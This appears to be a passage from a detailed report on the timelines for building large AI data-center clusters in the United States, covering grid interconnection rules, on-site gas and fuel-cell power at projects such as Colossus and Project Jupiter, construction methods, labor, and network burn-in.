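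The research firm BNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The delayed load is about a tenth of the queue but more than half of Texas's record peak demand. A developer who had met every condition of Senate Bill 6 by July could still lose four months or more, so a place in the queue is weak evidence that a project will meet its promised date.

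### Federal rules and PJM's proposal

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. Its authority over the Texas grid is very limited, because that grid is largely separate from the others. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy proposed that FERC standardize how large loads connect across the country. FERC responded in June 2026 by telling the regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. This fell short of what the administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*.

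PJM's version is FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). FERC suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that draws at least 50 MW at its peak and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. Almost any frontier cluster would qualify. PJM had to address four matters:

- how large customers apply, how PJM studies them, and what they must do once connected
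- what upgrades cost and how customers pay for them
- what service is available to customers who can reduce their demand when the grid is strained
- what terms apply to power plants that serve a large load at the same site or close by

FERC wants customers to sign agreements that commit them to a minimum payment, backed by financial security, according to the law firm White & Case. This protects other ratepayers if a data center is never built and makes speculative requests more expensive.

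FERC does not want the new rules to disrupt existing contracts, and it told PJM to allow reasonable time for agreements that are nearly complete. A developer with a signed agreement is therefore in a much better position than one whose project is still being studied.

FERC is handling data centers that share a site with a power plant separately. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to offer them three kinds of transmission service, which Troutman Energy Report's *FERC addresses arguments on rehearing and requires additional PJM tariff revisions* (2026) describes:

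| Service | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Network service | Firm power for the full load, with an interim interruptible service until the upgrades are finished |
| Firm contract demand | Firm power up to an agreed amount |
| Non-firm contract demand | Power up to an agreed amount, which PJM may interrupt |

The interim service could save the most time. Without it, a data center that wants full network service would probably have to wait for every necessary upgrade, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

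The rules for other large loads are still unsettled. On 9 October 2026, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that included an interim service and "bring your own new capacity" rules. The plan would have curtailed large customers without matching new generation. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC found this intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory.

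PJM filed its next proposal, Fast Energization, on 16 November. Under the proposal, PJM would study power plants and large loads together in a one-year process. Developers would get a first result from an early screening, then have to meet stricter readiness and financial requirements or leave the process. PJM would also offer an interim service during upgrades.

The one-year figure is PJM's own projection. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association instead expects the combined queue to slow down both new power plants and new customers (*The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, 2026). His objection deserves some weight because the association's members want to connect quickly. One risk is that a late change at a power plant could force PJM to restudy the data centers in the same group.

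PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by 16 March 2027. If FERC agrees and the first one-year study begins at once, the results would arrive around March 2028. A developer choosing a site now can't count on the faster process.

### Transformers and switchgear

A substation needs large transformers, which lower the voltage of the incoming power, and switchgear, which can cut off a circuit when something fails. The developer or the utility can order this equipment before the load study ends, but whoever does so takes the risk that the study will change the required rating or voltage.

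The wait for electrical equipment depends on the voltage, the size and the manufacturer, so a dated quotation for the exact unit is more reliable than an industry average. The experience of companies that ordered years ago is less reliable still. In April 2026, Bloomberg attributed a slowdown in data center construction to reliance on Chinese electrical parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the serious projects due in 2026 are on schedule, and they count equipment on order as one sign that a project is serious. Even if they are right, the progress of those projects is a poor guide to how long a new customer would wait.

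Transformers can also cause delays if they fail after delivery. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that a transformer explosion contributed to delays at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas. Planners should therefore ask whether the utility or the manufacturer has a compatible spare.

### Whether local opposition stops real projects

By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills for a moratorium, or temporary ban, on new data centers. Olivia Wang, an analyst at Sightline Climate, told Latitude Media that community resistance had become a "true material driver of attrition" among planned projects. In Michigan, the developers of a $1 billion data center withdrew their rezoning application in December 2025, after months of opposition over water, electricity and a lack of transparency. The township then imposed a six-month moratorium so that it could rewrite its zoning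 rules.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that such measures mostly affected projects that existed only on paper. They name four Indiana counties that enacted moratoriums, none of which had data centers. Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban passed by the legislature, had less than 5 MW planned. They also discuss rejected rezonings in Georgia and a withdrawn proposal in Prince William County, Virginia, and say that nearly all such projects had no equipment on order, no connection agreement and no delivery due in 2026. They accept that opposition can delay a well-funded project, and cite the New Mexico campus as an example.

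Sightline's own numbers partly support them. It had recorded only nine cancellations by early 2026, while tracking 777 projects of more than 50 MW announced since January 2024.

The two sides are largely discussing different projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues defend a forecast for 2026, and a data center due that year should have had its zoning long before. A company that starts looking for land in December 2026 has no equipment, agreement or zoning, so both sides would consider it exposed to delays.

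Events since June have also weakened the claim that moratoriums are imposed in unimportant places. Texas paused new connections in August. In September the board of Loudoun County, in northern Virginia's "data center alley", voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. After the November elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Much of that capacity is probably speculative too, but companies do build in these states.

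### Choices that shorten the wait

A site with an existing substation can save the time needed to build one if the substation and the lines behind it have spare capacity. If other customers have already reserved that capacity, the developer still has to wait for upgrades. The developer therefore needs to ask the utility how many megawatts it can supply by a given date without new equipment.

Taking over an industrial site may bring a working grid connection as well as a building. The developer should confirm that the right to draw power passes to the new owner and that the utility will not treat a data center as a new request. An old factory connection may be large enough to start with, but a frontier cluster will usually need more. A 50 MW connection supports about 36 MW of IT power if total power is 1.4 times IT power. That is enough for roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents with chips like those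 in Abilene's first buildings. Colossus 1 started with more than twice that many in 2024.

Accepting interruptions probably offers the largest saving for a big new site. Epoch AI describes arrangements in which a data center cuts its demand sharply for 1% to 5% of the time, during peak demand, in exchange for power it could not otherwise get. That is between 88 and 438 hours a year. In the worst case, the cluster stops completely for 5% of the time. If it can start a year earlier on those terms, a rival that waits for firm power needs 20 years to catch up in total computing:

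- 0.95 × *t* = *t* − 1, so *t* = 20 years.

Restarting interrupted training runs would add some time, but not enough to change the conclusion. The calculation assumes the interruptible service is available a year sooner, and the developer should get that commitment in writing. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that FERC has approved a non-firm service for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid region in the central United States. The Energy Secretary's 2025 proposal included a 60-day study for customers that accept curtailment or can run their own generators, according to Enchanted Rock's *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand*. Enchanted Rock sells on-site power, so it stands to gain from such a rule. PJM's current proposal, however, is for a one-year process.

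Air pollution rules can keep a data center from running its diesel generators through every interruption in grid power. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permitting requirements. Epoch AI estimates that the generators for a gigawatt campus could reach that limit within a few hours, well before they had run for even 88 hours in a year. The operator would have to pause some of the computing, install batteries, or get a permit for a cleaner source of power on site.

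## Generating power on site

A developer that generates its own power doesn't have to wait for a grid study or new transmission lines. But it needs generating equipment, gas and an air permit, and the slowest of these can hold up the whole cluster. At least three of Stargate's seven sites will use on-site gas plants to avoid the grid queues, which probably saves time but raises the cost, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). xAI got power for its two Colossus sites within months, but at the Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, buildings were standing without power in November 2026.

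### How long the equipment takes to arrive

Large gas turbines have the longest wait. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, said in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with 80 GW of orders and reserved production slots, stretching into 2029. It planned to make about 20 GW a year from mid-2026, so 80 GW is about four years of production. In June 2026 Knuhtsen and colleagues still described turbine lead times as "multiple years". A buyer without a reserved slot may therefore wait longer for a large turbine than for a grid connection.

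Small turbines, many of them derived from aircraft engines, produce roughly 15 to 50 MW each. Some come on trailers, and GE Vernova advertises that its TM2500 can be installed in about 11 days, which doesn't include the time needed to find one. The permit application for one of the New Mexico gas plants listed 34 turbines of two models, "depending on availability for purchase". Renting is quicker if a rental company has units free, but a few large customers can use up the available fleet.

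Piston engines that burn gas are smaller still, and manufacturers build them in greater numbers. In January 2026 Caterpillar announced a 2 GW engine order for a data center campus in West Virginia, with deliveries from September 2026 to August 2027, 8 to 19 months after the announcement.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Their main supplier, Bloom Energy, said in 2025 that it had delivered a working system to Oracle in 55 days, after promising it in 90. A whole campus would take much longer. Bloom planned to have the capacity to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, and at that rate a 2 GW campus would need its entire output for about a year.

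Batteries can arrive within months, but they only store power. AI clusters need them because thousands of chips start and stop work at the same time, which changes the demand for power faster than a turbine can adjust its output.

| Source of power | Approximate wait | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 2 years for the study, then construction | PJM, November 2026 |
| Large gas turbines | about 4 years | GE Vernova's backlog and planned output, December 2025 |
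| Small turbines, rented | weeks to months | The rental company has free units |
| Small turbines, new | can be years | Knuhtsen and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Piston engines | 8–19 months | Caterpillar's 2 GW order, January 2026 |
| Fuel cells | 2–3 months for a small system, about a year for 2 GW | Bloom Energy, 2025 |

Several of these figures are about a year old and come from companies that want to sell equipment. They also cover only delivery. A campus without a grid connection must also buy and wait for spare generators, because nothing else can take over when one fails. The original New Mexico plants would have produced more than 2.8 GW, according to Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use*, which is at least 27% more than the 2.2 GW Epoch AI expects the campus to need.

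### Rented turbines at Colossus 1

When Colossus 1 started in September 2024, its 100,000 H100s needed about 139 MW of IT power, or roughly 195 MW with cooling and losses. The local utility could supply about 50 MW. xAI covered most of the rest with rented gas turbines on trailers and used Tesla batteries to smooth the load. The first new substation, with 150 MW, began supplying the site around May 2025. The turbines let xAI run most of the cluster about eight months earlier than the grid would have allowed.

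xAI did not wait for an air permit. It treated the turbines as temporary equipment, which in its view could run for up to a year without one. By spring 2025 environmental lawyers had counted as many as 35 turbines in aerial photographs, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines (247 MW) in July 2025, ten months after the cluster started.

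### The plant in Mississippi and the lawsuits

For Colossus 2, xAI installed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, at a former Duke Energy power plant. Epoch AI suggests xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get approval faster. A satellite image from 8 September 2025 showed several turbines in place but not fully connected. Six weeks later they looked connected, and the battery facility beside the data center looked complete. Epoch AI counts the first 239 MW of IT power from that date. By June 2026 the power equipment could support about 900 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI expects the equipment to support 1.5 GW by February 2027.

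xAI again ran turbines before it had a permit for them. Mississippi's regulators allowed this for turbines they considered mobile and temporary, and in March 2026 they approved 41 permanent ones. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued under the Clean Air Act. It alleges that xAI unlawfully installed and ran dozens of turbines, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*. The plant allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*).

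The federal government sided with xAI. The Justice Department claimed the power to end the NAACP's suit, but in October 2026 Judge Debra Brown allowed it only to join the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reports that the department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it can end the case.

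On 30 October Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling weakens the argument that let xAI start early, but she has not decided whether xAI broke the law. Southaven residents have also filed a separate proposed class action over the plant's noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

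Fines alone might not deter another company from copying xAI. The maximum civil penalty under the Clean Air Act is about $124,000 a day for each violation, or $45 million a year. If a court counted two dozen turbines as separate violations, a year's penalties could reach about $1.1 billion, or 3% of the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 has cost. An order to switch off the turbines would be far more damaging, because the cluster depends on them. Anthropic and Cursor, which also use Colossus 2, share that risk.

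### Two gas plants just under the limit in New Mexico

The developers of the Doña Ana County campus, known as Project Jupiter, applied for permits before building their power plant. STACK Infrastructure is developing the campus for Oracle, which will supply computing to OpenAI. A state law on microgrids, local power systems that can run apart from the public grid, made the plan possible. According to *How a law to allow microgrids made way for a massive data* (Guzmán, 2026), critics say a last-minute amendment let the project avoid public regulation.

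In November 2025 the developers applied for air permits for two gas plants, East and West. The federal rules for major new sources of pollution apply to a plant of this kind if it can emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year. (This is separate from the 100-ton threshold for operating permits.) A major source needs a longer review and stricter pollution controls. The developers asked for nitrogen oxide limits just below the threshold:

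| Plant | Requested limit, tons a year | Possible emissions according to the state |
|---|---|---|
| East | 248.90 | up to 521 |
| West | 249.97 | up to 388 |
| Both | 498.87 | up to 909 |

West's limit was 0.03 tons, or 60 pounds, a year below the threshold. Treated as one source, the two plants would have been at almost twice the threshold. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the state's environment department found the limits too close to the threshold to be enforceable. The plants were also much larger than the 700 to 900 MW the developers had indicated when the county's commissioners approved $165 billion in bonds for the project in September 2025.

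On 27 April 2026, after the state had postponed its decision to July, the developers withdrew both applications and applied to use Bloom fuel cells instead. Robin (2026), writing for Oracle in *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan*, says this would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92%. That is consistent with the new estimate of 37 tons a year, down from the 499 tons requested before.

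The fuel cells solved much of the pollution problem and avoided the wait for turbines, but they still needed the same gas pipeline.

### The missing pipeline

Transwestern, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Energy Transfer, had agreed to deliver gas from 15 August 2026. It planned 17.8 miles of pipe for $60.2 million, according to the Federal Register (2026). That cost is less than 0.04% of the bonds approved for the campus.

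In January 2026 Transwestern applied for federal approval through the quick "prior notice" route, which lets a small pipeline go ahead unless someone objects. FERC's staff objected in April because a finding from the state's historic preservation office was missing. Transwestern did not supply it by 13 May, so the project moved to a full case-by-case review, according to FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026). FERC planned to issue its environmental assessment on 4 September and gave other agencies until 3 December for their federal authorisations. The notice sets no date for FERC's own decision.

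The pipeline also needed land. New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused a right-of-way across state trust land in March and again in July, citing minimal revenue and environmental concerns (D'Ammassa 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). The federal government authorised 16 miles across federal land after a 14-day environmental review (Grant County Beat, *BLM issues rights of way for Green Chile natural gas pipeline*). If both figures describe the same route, less than two miles lie outside federal land. FERC approval might get the pipeline across the state's portion, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that approved pipeline companies can take state land through eminent domain, but that could require another court case.

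The pipeline dispute then delayed the air permit. In August the hearing officer, Shepherd (2026), asked the parties whether, without its fuel supply, the plant could still be "completed in a reasonable time", as state rules require. According to News From The States, the state Supreme Court paused the permit hearing, due to start on 14 September, after a clean energy group argued that it was premature without an approved pipeline. Salas (2026) reports in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* that the court lifted the pause on 17 September and rejected the group's challenge.

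The federal review is also in dispute. In October, New Mexico's attorney general called FERC's assessment inadequate because it left out the effects of the data center (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review of proposed Project Jupiter gas*).

Oracle has considered bringing in gas by truck (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). The campus needs about 400 million cubic feet a day. A tanker of liquefied gas holds roughly 0.8 million, so replacing the pipeline would take about 500 loads a day, or one every three minutes. Starting with 100 MW of fuel cells would take about 20 loads a day, which is feasible, but the cells would power less than 5% of the campus.

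### Oracle's date and SemiAnalysis's date

On its June 2026 earnings call, Oracle forecast delivery to its customer in the first half of 2027. The same month, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis moved their estimate of first power to 2029, arguing that neither the FERC records nor normal construction times supported Oracle's date.

In August Transwestern delayed the pipeline's start from August 2026 to February 2027, while Oracle said the project "remains on schedule", according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026). In October the developers had still not begun work on the power plant because they were waiting for the air permit (Gentin, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*, 2026). That month they changed the fuel cell design to cut the plant's permitted emissions by about 35%, according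 to Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases*.

In early November the state and the developers asked to delay the permit hearing. Gentin (2026) reports in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality* that this was the first time the developers had wanted to slow the permit down.

| Requirement | Earlier date | Latest position |
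|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Decision by 22 April 2026 | Undecided; request to delay the hearing, November 2026 |
| Gas pipeline | 15 August 2026 | February 2027 at the earliest |
| Power plant | Operating in late 2026 | Construction not started, October 2026 |
| First use | First half of 2027 (Oracle) | "On schedule" (Oracle, August 2026); 2029 (SemiAnalysis, June 2026) |

Oracle's date now looks unlikely if "delivery" means a data center running at scale. To meet it, Oracle would need the permit, the pipeline and a large part of the fuel cell plant within about seven months. It could hand over a building sooner, or power a small part of one with trucked gas. The site's small grid connection can also supply power for testing and the initial ramp-up. SemiAnalysis's date of 2029 may be too late, since the federal land approval took only two weeks and fuel cells are quick to install. First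 power at scale in 2028 seems plausible, though this is a rough guess and depends mostly on the state land.

### When on-site generation saves time

A planner can compare on-site generation with the grid by listing the wait for each requirement and taking the longest. The table shows this comparison for three invented projects, assuming that all steps start together and a grid connection takes 36 months.

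| Months from the decision to build | Engines, gas line at the site | Engines, new pipeline | Large turbines, gas line at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hall | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Generators | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Gas supply | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| Air permit | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| First power for computing | 16 | 30 | 48 |
| Saved compared with the grid | 20 | 6 | none |

In the second project, getting the engines six months earlier would save no time. Project Jupiter's switch to fuel cells had a similar limitation. The steps also don't always run in parallel, because a developer normally needs the air permit before starting to build the plant. If the permit in the first project took 12 months and installing the engines took another 8 months, first power would come after 20 months instead of 16.

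Sites with a gas line and an old industrial or power plant permit are therefore worth paying for, though the developer has to check whether the line has enough capacity and whether the new generators can use any part of the permit. A grid connection is still useful later. Colossus 1 used its turbines mainly to supply power until its substation was ready, and a developer with the same plan can rent equipment for a year or two. The rental contract should run past the utility's promised date, because a late substation would otherwise leave a working cluster without power.

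## Constructing the halls and installing the cluster

Equipping a data center usually takes longer than putting up its structure. At Stargate Abilene, Building 4 had its roof less than seven months after Crusoe started the later buildings, but Epoch AI estimates that its chips began running about eight months after the roof was on. When a satellite image shows a finished roof, roughly half the work therefore probably remains.

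### The order of the work

Crews first level the ground and pour the foundations, which took about three months at Abilene, judging by the dates for land clearing and the start of vertical construction. The steel frame, roof and walls take another three or four months. In Building Design+Construction's *What hyperscale data centers teach the construction industry*, a contractor on Abilene's first two buildings attributes part of the speed to bringing in suppliers while the design could still change. This let the team break ground ten weeks after the first design meeting and get steel to the site in about six weeks. Factories made more than 600 finished wall panels in two months, and crews put them up in as little as seven days, a job that might normally take eight weeks.

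During fit-out, electricians install transformers, switchgear and backup batteries, while pipe fitters connect chillers, pumps and coolant pipes. OpenSpace, a construction software company, calls this the densest and riskiest stretch of the build, because crews from different trades work in the same space at once and later work hides earlier mistakes. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, most critical electrical equipment still takes more than a year to arrive, which is longer than the shell takes to build. Large companies therefore order it well before the structure goes up. Giga Energy, which makes power equipment, estimates that power and cooling account for 55–65% of a data center's cost without the chips, and the shell for 13–14%.

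Companies can install racks hall by hall. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, and the first building was fully working in late September, so installation, cabling and testing took three to four months. Colossus 1 started training 19 days after its first rack arrived, but possibly on only a small part of the cluster.

Commissioning overlaps with much of this work. Engineers test each system as crews finish it, then test the systems together. Before the servers arrive, they can test with load banks, large electric heaters that draw as much power as the servers will. They also cut the main supply to see whether the backup takes over.

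| Step | Approximate duration | What can overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ground and foundations | 3 months | Factories make the steel, wall panels and power modules |
| Steel, roof and walls | 3–4 months | Fit-out starts in the parts that already have a roof |
| Power and cooling equipment | 4–5 months | Crews finish one hall while they equip the next |
| Racks, network and commissioning | 3–4 months per building | Finished halls can start computing |
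| Burn-in and first stable job | 3–5 weeks per hall, 1–2 months for a large cluster | Halls can run their tests separately |

The first four durations are estimates from Abilene's dates, and the last is a rough guess. The first four steps take 13 to 16 months if done one after another, close to the 16 months that Abilene's first building took. The contractor handed over the first halls after 11 months and all eight halls of the first two buildings in under 18 months.

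Handing over halls one at a time helps a company that can use a small cluster. If a building has four halls and crews fill one a month, the first can start computing three months before the last. A training job that needs the whole building can't start any sooner, because it requires the last hall and the network connecting the halls.

### Choosing a type of building

New data centers are being built faster. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), from the satellite-monitoring company SynMax, covers 138 American projects due in 2025. It found that the median construction time had fallen by five months and that large campuses took no longer to build than small facilities. The median excludes tents, so they did not cause the drop.

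Converting an existing building saves more time if the building has enough space and power. xAI converted the Memphis factory in about four months. One Stargate site, in Lordstown, Ohio, uses a Foxconn plant that already has a substation, though Epoch AI expects its capacity to be no more than about 0.3 GW. Meta emptied five of its data centers and turned them into a single cluster of 129,000 H100s "in a matter of months" (Meta, 2025), but had to give up the computing those buildings had been providing.

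Old data centers often lack the liquid cooling that newer chips need. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta fitted 83,000 GB200 GPUs into five air-cooled buildings of about 30 MW each. Beside every rack of 36 GPUs, Meta placed two more racks that cool the liquid with air. A set of 72 GPUs therefore occupies six racks instead of one, and the cluster needs roughly 4,600 cooling racks. The cooling racks use only about 3% as much power as the servers, so their main drawback is the floor space they take up.

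Prefabrication moves work from the site to a factory. Giga Energy's *How Giga Builds AI-Ready Data Centers* advertises a construction phase of as little as eight weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months for conventional methods, but its schedule puts final commissioning in months eight to ten. Prefabrication requires the owner to settle the design early, which is risky when the chips are new. Ardestani and colleagues write that Meta plans power and cooling 6 to 12 months before new accelerators become available, using limited data from the vendors. If the chips' requirements change after the factory has built the modules, the owner may have to modify or replace them.

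Meta's tents are the most extreme attempt to shorten construction. They are made of waterproof fabric over an aluminium frame, according to Fast Company Middle East. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he did not want to spend four years on concrete buildings. SynMax timed one tent project at eight weeks from land clearing to the first structures. But overall, Meta's 11 projects took longer than the industry average, which suggests that the building method affected construction time more than the company did.

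Tom's Hardware's *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* gives a similar figure of three months for a tent at Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, compared with two to three years for the ordinary buildings there. That figure may be too short, because it counts from a permit date in April 2026, while Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* records power or cooling equipment beside what appear to be the same tents in January.

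Tents can be built quickly, but they can't operate until they have electricity. On another part of the campus, Meta began clearing land around June 2025 and had roofs on five tents by January 2026. In October, Epoch AI projected that these tents would start operating on 30 November 2026, once their gas plant was ready. That would be 18 months after land clearing began, two months longer than Abilene's first building took. Six more tents looked finished in August 2026 but may not have power until the third quarter of 2028.

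A tent is also less reliable than an ordinary building. Meta's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025) explains that a tent has a single main power supply, whose failure can switch off 30 MW at once. Meta's ordinary buildings have two. Data Centre Magazine (2026) adds that the tents have no backup diesel generators. In 2022 and 2023, substation failures at Meta's ordinary sites took two days and three months to repair. No servers lost power, but a tent could have been without power until the repairs were finished.

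| Type and example | Time | Saved compared with Abilene's 16 months | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted factory, Colossus 1 | about 4 months on site | about 12 months | Choice of location and size |
| Emptied data centers, Meta | "a matter of months" | Probably most of a year | The buildings' previous use, and floor space if chips need liquid cooling |
| Prefabricated parts, Nebius in New Jersey | 10–11 months from announcement, about 20 from land clearing | 5–6 months, or none | Late design changes |
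| Tents, Meta in Ohio | 18 months, as projected | None, because power was late | Second power supply and backup generators |

Lower reliability can be worth accepting for training. If a tent really starts a year earlier than a building and later loses power for three months, its owner is still nine months ahead. An outage is more disruptive for a job that spans a tent and other buildings, because the whole job stops when the tent loses power and can resume only on the remaining chips.

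### How 50 MW in New Jersey took more than four months

Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, rents a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, and probably runs it for Microsoft. The developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. It planned to save time with precast concrete and extensive prefabrication. In March 2025, Nebius promised construction in "just 20 weeks" in *We're introducing the 300 MW New Jersey region and expanding to Iceland*, and DataOne aimed to deliver the first 50 MW in about four months. The table compares DataOne's dated targets with Knuhtsen and colleagues' reconstruction.

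| Date | Target | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 25 MW | None |
| September 2025 | 50 MW | None; chillers for 25 MW going onto the roof |
| October 2025 | – | 25 MW |
| December 2025 | 100 MW | 25 MW; more chillers still to install |
| January–February 2026 | – | 50 MW |

The shell went up quickly. A DataOne executive blamed the first two months of delay on late deliveries from a few suppliers. The remaining four to five months were spent mostly on installing and testing the power and cooling equipment. In September 2025 the executive still said delivery was imminent, but the second half of the chillers was not in place three months later. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider 10 to 11 months very fast for the industry.

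That figure excludes site preparation. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* dates land clearing to 31 May 2024, about 20 months before the first 50 MW was complete. Abilene's first building, with twice the capacity, took 16 months by the same measure.

Both estimates of the 50 MW rely largely on the building's chillers, which show how much heat it can remove but not how much power it draws. Cleanview lists only about 5 MW from the grid and says the on-site plant is not yet operating. The building may therefore have had enough cooling for 50 MW of chips before it had enough power to run them, unless temporary generators covered the difference.

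Power supply has also complicated the later phases. DataOne replaced its planned gas engines with fuel cells. The city then issued two stop-construction orders, alleging that work on the fuel cells and a gas tank had begun without approval, according to WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center*. The city has since approved the plan (WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*). In January 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A massive and controversial AI data center is under construction* still gave late 2026 as the target for the full 300 MW, but Epoch AI counted 50 MW in July.

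Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, had similar problems. The company had promised to start handing over capacity by mid-2025, then blamed the delay on permits, weather, construction and a redesign for Nvidia's GB200 systems. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that several buildings had no chillers in late October 2025. For both projects, the number of installed chillers would have been a better guide to progress than the state of the shell.

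### Electricians and pipe fitters

Construction executives say their sites are short of electricians and pipe fitters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, which cites the Financial Times but doesn't give the number of unfilled jobs. LVI Associates (2025) calls hiring delays one of the main reasons that projects fall behind schedule, but it is a recruitment firm and gives no figures.

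The Abilene site had about 9,500 workers at its peak and 5,000 to 6,000 on a typical day. Its facility power is roughly 1.15 GW, so the typical workforce was almost 5,000 people per gigawatt. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* forecasts about 15 GW of new American capacity in 2026. If each gigawatt needed that many workers for two years, building at that pace would keep about 140,000 people on site at any time. This is a rough estimate for all trades, and smaller or more prefabricated projects could differ a lot.

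The contractor at Abilene says the main difficulty there was giving thousands of people safe access to the same few areas without the trades getting in each other's way, rather than headcount. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that Abilene could attract workers partly because companies paid inflated wages and provided housing. A developer with less money may have to wait for workers instead of paying more for them. Prefabrication eases both the crowding and the labor shortage because fewer people have to work in the hall.

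It is unclear how much the shortage delays projects. Tom's Hardware reported that SynMax's data pointed to possible delays at 40% of sites, but OpenAI and Oracle said their projects were on schedule. SynMax also writes that projects already under construction are on schedule and that most delays occur before land clearing. SynMax may be comparing progress with its own forecasts instead of the companies' promises, which would explain part of the contradiction.

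### Switching on tens of thousands of chips

The network is perhaps the hardest part of a new cluster to get working quickly, according to *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026). Installers have to connect hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables. Construction dust can get into the connectors and make a link fail, corrupt data or "flap" (repeatedly drop out and come back). Technicians disable the bad links until they can repair them.

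A company can start training before it has repaired every link if the network can route around the faulty ones. In a test with 10% of links disabled, Nvidia's system lost about 11% of its bandwidth, while ordinary Ethernet lost disproportionately more. Nvidia sells the system, but OpenAI's experience with different networking software also supports this claim. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes links that constantly drop and reconnect on a cluster OpenAI uses for frontier models, where repairing them is a very low priority. During a job on 50,000 GPUs, one faulty optical part cut throughput by about 25% for a minute before the job returned to full speed.

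Waiting for a cluster without faults would be futile anyway, because new faults would soon appear. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs whose network links each last five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so the first failure should come after about 43,800 ÷ 100,000 = 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes.

Faulty chips and servers tend to show up early. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that many jobs on newly introduced accelerators failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any computation had begun. SIGMA's developers now test each server before a job can use it. The two clusters used for the open model OLMo 2 also needed an initial testing period. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports problems as simple as badly seated cables and servers listed in the wrong order in the communication software. Another new cluster, with thousands of GPUs, had a high failure rate at first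 but eventually reached 99% effective training time (*BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*, 2025).

Engineers find weak parts by running the equipment at full load for days, a process called burn-in. RDP's *Burn-In and Validation for GPU Clusters*, a guide from an Indian server maker, recommends three to seven days. But *Guard* (2026) warns that a server can pass burn-in and still run slowly during long training jobs. The chips in a job work in step, so one slow server holds up all the others. Software can also cause slowdowns. Khashab and colleagues traced one to a background process and another to a wrong setting.

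Burn-in can also expose fittings that are likely to leak coolant. RDP describes cooling incidents as rare but serious, because a leak can damage expensive equipment. This is a vendor's judgement without published leak rates, so it isn't enough to set a precise allowance.

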